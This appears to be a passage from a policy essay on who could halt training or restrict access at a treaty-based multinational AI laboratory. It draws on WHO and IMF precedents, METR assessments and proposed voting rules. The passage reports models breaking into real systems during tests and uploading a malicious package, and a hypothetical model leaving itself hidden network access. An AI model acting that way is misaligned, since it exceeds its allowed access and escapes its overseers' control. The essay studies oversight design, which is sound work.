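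MacAskill thinks being able to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable, but he mentions no director and sets out no emergency procedure. His list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model but not when to stop training one. The United States could block a halt either way. It could order one alone if stopping is an ordinary decision, but would need help if stopping requires a two-thirds vote. The other eight founders hold 15 percent between them, just enough to bring the American share to 67 percent.

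The leaders of all the founding states would also have access to kill switches in the data centers. MacAskill intends these to protect against an American takeover, but they would also let governments shut the project down before its managers had decided anything.

Recent draft treaties mostly try to stop frontier development instead of sharing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, govern the agreement while a technical body coordinates restrictions and inspections. Few governments would have to approve changes, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. Two states would therefore hold much of the discretion in a crisis. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other drafts, including a framework convention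 and a global cap on computing power.

### How a laboratory compares with the WHO and the IMF

| Factor | WHO | IMF | Multinational AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days or weeks to judge an outbreak | Sometimes days before a default | Possibly hours for a break-in; months for a new model |
| Information | Governments hold much of it | Staff know more than the Board | Management holds the models and the test results |
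| Money and hardware | Depends on dues and earmarked gifts | Members have subscribed the capital | Needs constant supplies of money, chips and electricity |
| Powerful hosts | Switzerland has little influence | The United States has great influence | The host could take over the computers |
| Judging success | Hard when a precaution works | Debt figures give an answer after some years | Hard for outsiders; staff can test the model again |
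| Reversibility | It can withdraw a warning, but lost trade is gone | It cannot take back a loan at will | It can end a halt in a day but cannot recall a published model |

The faster a laboratory is progressing, the more progress it loses during a halt. METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the American developer Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a 90-day halt loses about six months of progress at the earlier pace. Across the whole range, it loses between four and nine months.

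A laboratory with competitors could also lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. By December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was about three months behind. A 90-day halt could erase that lead. Members would start weighing the loss in the first week, whereas the euro area could tolerate the IMF's exemption for Greece for years.

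A laboratory's management would have its greatest advantage in information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR extensive internal data but kept the right to redact it from the published text. It removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which important evidence was missing.

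Private data also changed the assessment of an earlier report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two.

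If a laboratory's emergency powers depended on a threshold like this one, its director could largely decide whether an emergency existed by choosing between "just under two" and "about two". A board of governments might also see less than METR did. Under the MAGIC proposal, for example, the laboratory would vet its research before sharing it even with scientists from member countries. But METR's staff saw the evidence that the public could not, so a laboratory can keep secrets from rivals without keeping them from an inspector. Even with access to the evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers both remained unsure how to interpret much of it.

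A director can halt training with a single instruction but can continue it only while members keep paying and the host keeps the electricity on. U Thant was in a similar position with the UN force in Egypt in 1967. No state could force UN troops to stay at their posts, though, while a host government could send its own engineers into a data center to restart the machines.

### Halting work for 90 days

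The most likely emergencies may be those a laboratory causes itself. Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide their actions. CNN reported a similar case at Meta in August. METR investigated how AI agents behaved when an OpenAI test led to the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

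A laboratory director who declares an emergency after such an incident also admits a mistake, whereas a WHO Director-General does not cause the epidemics that need a declaration. The pressure to hide the incident could easily be stronger than the temptation to exaggerate it, so concealment may be a greater danger here than the "emergency trap".

Suppose ten states run a joint laboratory under a treaty. The host provides half the money and most of the chips, and it has 40 percent of the votes. Board decisions need two-thirds. The board must approve every training run and every release, but the treaty does not specify who may stop them. During a security test, the newest model breaks into a real company's network. The director halts training of its successor and, for 90 days, restricts member governments to an older model.

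Nobody authorized the director in advance to order this halt, so the director has seized the discretion, although a lawyer might find an implied power in the laboratory's duty to work safely. The question is whether the director may still order such a halt without asking permission two years later, under a written rule or by accepted practice.

Of the 17 powers counted earlier, 11 lasted. All four that members regarded as successes lasted, and none of the four that they regarded as failures did. Because these groups are too small to justify certainty, a standard correction adds one imaginary survivor and one imaginary ending to each. The starting estimates for whether a power will last are then five out of six (83 percent) after a success and one out of six (17 percent) after a failure. If the result is unknown, the same correction applied to all 17 powers gives 12 out of 19 (63 percent).

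A laboratory also differs from the organizations behind these numbers, so the last column below moves each figure halfway towards 50 percent, which is what someone who thought the record was irrelevant would forecast. The choice of halfway is a judgment, and readers who trust the analogy more or less than this can adjust the figures accordingly.

| What follows the halt | Most likely outcome | Chance that the power lasts, from past cases | After allowing for the weak analogy |
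|---|---|---|---|
| Visible success | Codified with limits | 83 percent | 67 percent |
| Apparent false alarm | Rolled back, or allowed only with approval | 17 percent | 33 percent |
| Backing from the host alone, result unclear | Survives on paper, with the host deciding when to use it | 63 percent | 57 percent |

The order of the first two rows is more reliable than the numbers. A visible success is very likely, perhaps 85 percent, to leave the director with more room to act than an apparent false alarm would. The evidence cannot show whether the true figure after a success is 60 or 80 percent.

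**Visible success.** Engineers discover that the model had also left itself hidden access to three other networks, and that the half-trained successor does this more often. They close the access and change the training, and the attacked company publicly thanks the laboratory. The board would probably ask the director to do the same next time, as the World Health Assembly did during SARS. Written rules would follow, with conditions such as early notice to governments and a duty to consult experts.

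The two parts of the director's order might not be equally likely to survive. Members can easily accept a rule that lets the director pause training, but a restriction on their own access is harder to accept because they pay for the model and may have built public services on it. The chance that the access restriction survives is probably closer to even.

The director might keep the power without being independent. Only about four of the 11 powers that lasted clearly gave more weight to the staff's own judgment. Applying that share to the 67 percent chance of keeping the power gives roughly one chance in four that the director would both keep it and control its use. The chance may be somewhat higher because ordering a halt, like issuing a WHO warning, takes little money.

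**Apparent false alarm.** Investigators blame the break-in on a wrongly connected cable, and tests find nothing unusual in the successor. Meanwhile, a rival company has released a better model. Critics would ask why one official could delay ten governments by three months. After swine flu, the WHO's critics had to seek procedural concessions because the treaty already gave the Director-General the power to declare an emergency. The laboratory's treaty doesn't address the director's power to order a halt, so the board would only need to tell the director not to do it again. It might still allow a halt of a few days pending a vote.

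An inquiry into a false alarm could matter more than any rule because of its effect on the director's successors. They might hesitate to stop a model that is dangerous, much as Margaret Chan may have hesitated over Ebola after swine flu.

**If only the host supports the halt**, perhaps because it distrusts some of the other members, the nine others cannot overrule the director. They want their access back, but they have 60 percent of the votes and need two-thirds. The 90-day limit may not help them either, because it is the director's own promise. Unless the treaty requires a vote on day 91, the director can extend the restriction with only the host's support. If an extension did require a vote, the host would need the support of other members holding almost 27 percent of the total vote.

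None of the 17 cases matches this one exactly, so the 57 percent is the least reliable figure in the table. The Congo operation comes closest, because American support helped Hammarskjöld keep his post but could not make his opponents pay. The nine members could likewise withhold money or start a laboratory of their own. There is perhaps a two-in-three chance that the host's wishes would count for more than the director's judgment in the next emergency.

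### Why a prevented disaster may look like a false alarm

When a halt prevents a disaster, outsiders can't tell that it was needed. Suppose a laboratory faces 100 alarms like the one above, 20 of which would end in disaster if nobody acted. The director halts work every time, which prevents 18 of the 20 disasters. Two disasters still happen, and the other 98 alarms end quietly. Outsiders can't distinguish the 18 prevented disasters from the 80 alarms that were never dangerous.

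Now suppose halts are useless. Then 20 alarms end in disaster and 80 end quietly, compared with 98 quiet endings if halts work. A board that thinks the two cases equally likely, and then sees one quiet ending, should raise its belief that halts work only from 50 percent to 55 percent (98 divided by 178). It will have learned much more about the drawbacks of halts, because every member knows what it could not do for 90 days.

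A director with excellent judgment would therefore mostly face alarms that looked false. If members treated an alarm that ended quietly as a failure, they would take the power away from good and bad directors alike.

The WHO cannot rerun an epidemic without the emergency measures, but a laboratory's engineers can keep a copy of the model, put it in a sealed network and see what it does. If it breaks out of one mock company after another, people can see that the emergency measures worked, even though the crisis ended quietly. The method has limits, since a model may behave differently in a test. Anthropic's incidents also show that staff can be wrong about whether a test network is sealed.

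### Whether a laboratory would be different

A laboratory's emergency powers might last longer than those of past secretariats because it could enforce its own orders. Governments could ignore the WHO's travel advice, but they could not ignore a laboratory that cut off their access to a model running on its computers. If a treaty banned competitors, they could not easily find another supplier. MAGIC's ban would begin at training runs of 10^24 computing operations. MacAskill's draft sets the limit a thousand times higher, which leaves more room for outside projects.

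Secretariats have also struggled to use new powers because their staff and budgets tended to grow more slowly after a crisis. A laboratory whose models did much of its work could expand without hiring anyone. Emergencies might also come so often that one halt ran into the next and members forgot what normal operation had been. Forethought has asked whether the first developer of AGI could become a de facto world government, in which case its management would not need the board's support.

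The opposite prediction is that governments would take over long before this. In Stone's account of informal governance, a powerful state intervenes when its stakes are high, and few things would matter more to a government than control of the most capable AI. The IMF's history supports this prediction, since its management seems to have lost independence as its crisis loans grew. To guard against such a takeover, MacAskill proposes not only the kill switches but also encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founders, so that the United States could not simply seize the data centers and carry on.

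In a major emergency, governments seem more likely than the director to control the laboratory, because technical control over a model would give the director little protection against the police of the country where the computers stand. The director could gain more autonomy from small incidents. If the director pauses a test twice a month and no minister notices, the pauses could become a routine power within a year. The laboratory's management might therefore be unusually free in minor emergencies, even though it would be unusually dependent on governments in major ones.

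A more basic objection is that we can learn almost nothing from the comparison. The WHO and the IMF advise, lend and coordinate, but neither builds a product that its members and their rivals badly want. In MacAskill's plan, a private company would build the AI, so emergency decisions might depend on a contract and on the company's managers. The 17 cases come from three organizations, and ten involve money or troops. Emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants, or groundings of aircraft fleets, might be a better guide to how people judge a costly precaution, although regulators usually order those stops.

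This objection applies strongly to the percentages, which depend on how governments would react to events unlike any they have seen. It applies less to the findings about rules, which work the same way in a laboratory as in a lending institution. A member with 40 percent of the votes can block any decision that requires a two-thirds majority, and a power without an end date continues without a vote to renew it. Past cases are therefore a safer guide for designing the laboratory's rules than for making forecasts.

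### Rules to settle before the first emergency

Members should start by recording who may do what when there is no crisis. The record should cover stopping a training run, cutting off a member's access, disconnecting a model from the internet, moving or deleting its weights, and warning outsiders whose systems a model has entered. For each action, it should name the person who may act alone, the body that can reverse the decision, and everyone physically able to act, including the contractor and the host. Without such a record, a director can always claim afterwards that an unusual step was within existing powers, as the WHO's defenders did over the SARS travel warnings. One option is to limit the director to protective steps that others can reverse, and leave decisions to release or delete a model to the board.

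The lab's rules should also make emergency powers expire, rather than relying on the director's promise to give them up. The IMF's experience since 2020 suggests that members will often extend a deadline but will at least have to discuss it. Ninety days is too long for a first period if it sets the lab back six months. Two weeks would give investigators time to report and limit the damage from a mistake. The same facts should not justify a second emergency when the first runs out. Otherwise, the deadline will restrain the director as little as the WHO's limit on temporary recommendations does.

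When the deadline passes, a minority of members can restart a dangerous training run by refusing to extend the halt if everything returns to normal, or keep the laboratory closed if everything stays switched off. The record of ordinary powers offers a way to choose between these defaults. In the example, the board already had to approve every training run, so it makes sense to require its approval again before training resumes. A simple majority should be enough, since otherwise the host could keep the laboratory idle with its 40 percent. Members already had a right to access, so it should return unless the board votes to continue the restriction.

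That vote should require support from beyond the host, and the threshold for extending an emergency restriction should rise over time. The first extension might need a simple majority, which in the example means the host plus members with just over 10 percent of the votes. A later one might need two-thirds, or the host plus members with almost 27 percent. Intelsat's deadlock rule instead made some decisions easier after 60 days, which suited a project that had to keep launching satellites. The risk of a rising threshold is that members tired of the restriction may end it while the model is still dangerous. Members who fear that more than a director's abuse of power should keep the threshold constant.

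All of these votes depend on what the members know. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a useful minimum. An inspector chosen by the board should see the full evidence within days, and should have the right to tell every member what is missing from their version and whether the conclusions depend on it. The host should get its information at the same time as the other members, or it will decide before they can. Staff should preserve the model and its records for later tests. On the first day of a halt, the director should write down what harm the halt is meant to prevent and which test results would show that it was unnecessary. Members could then compare the evidence with a prediction made before anyone knew the outcome, instead of judging the director by whether a disaster happened.
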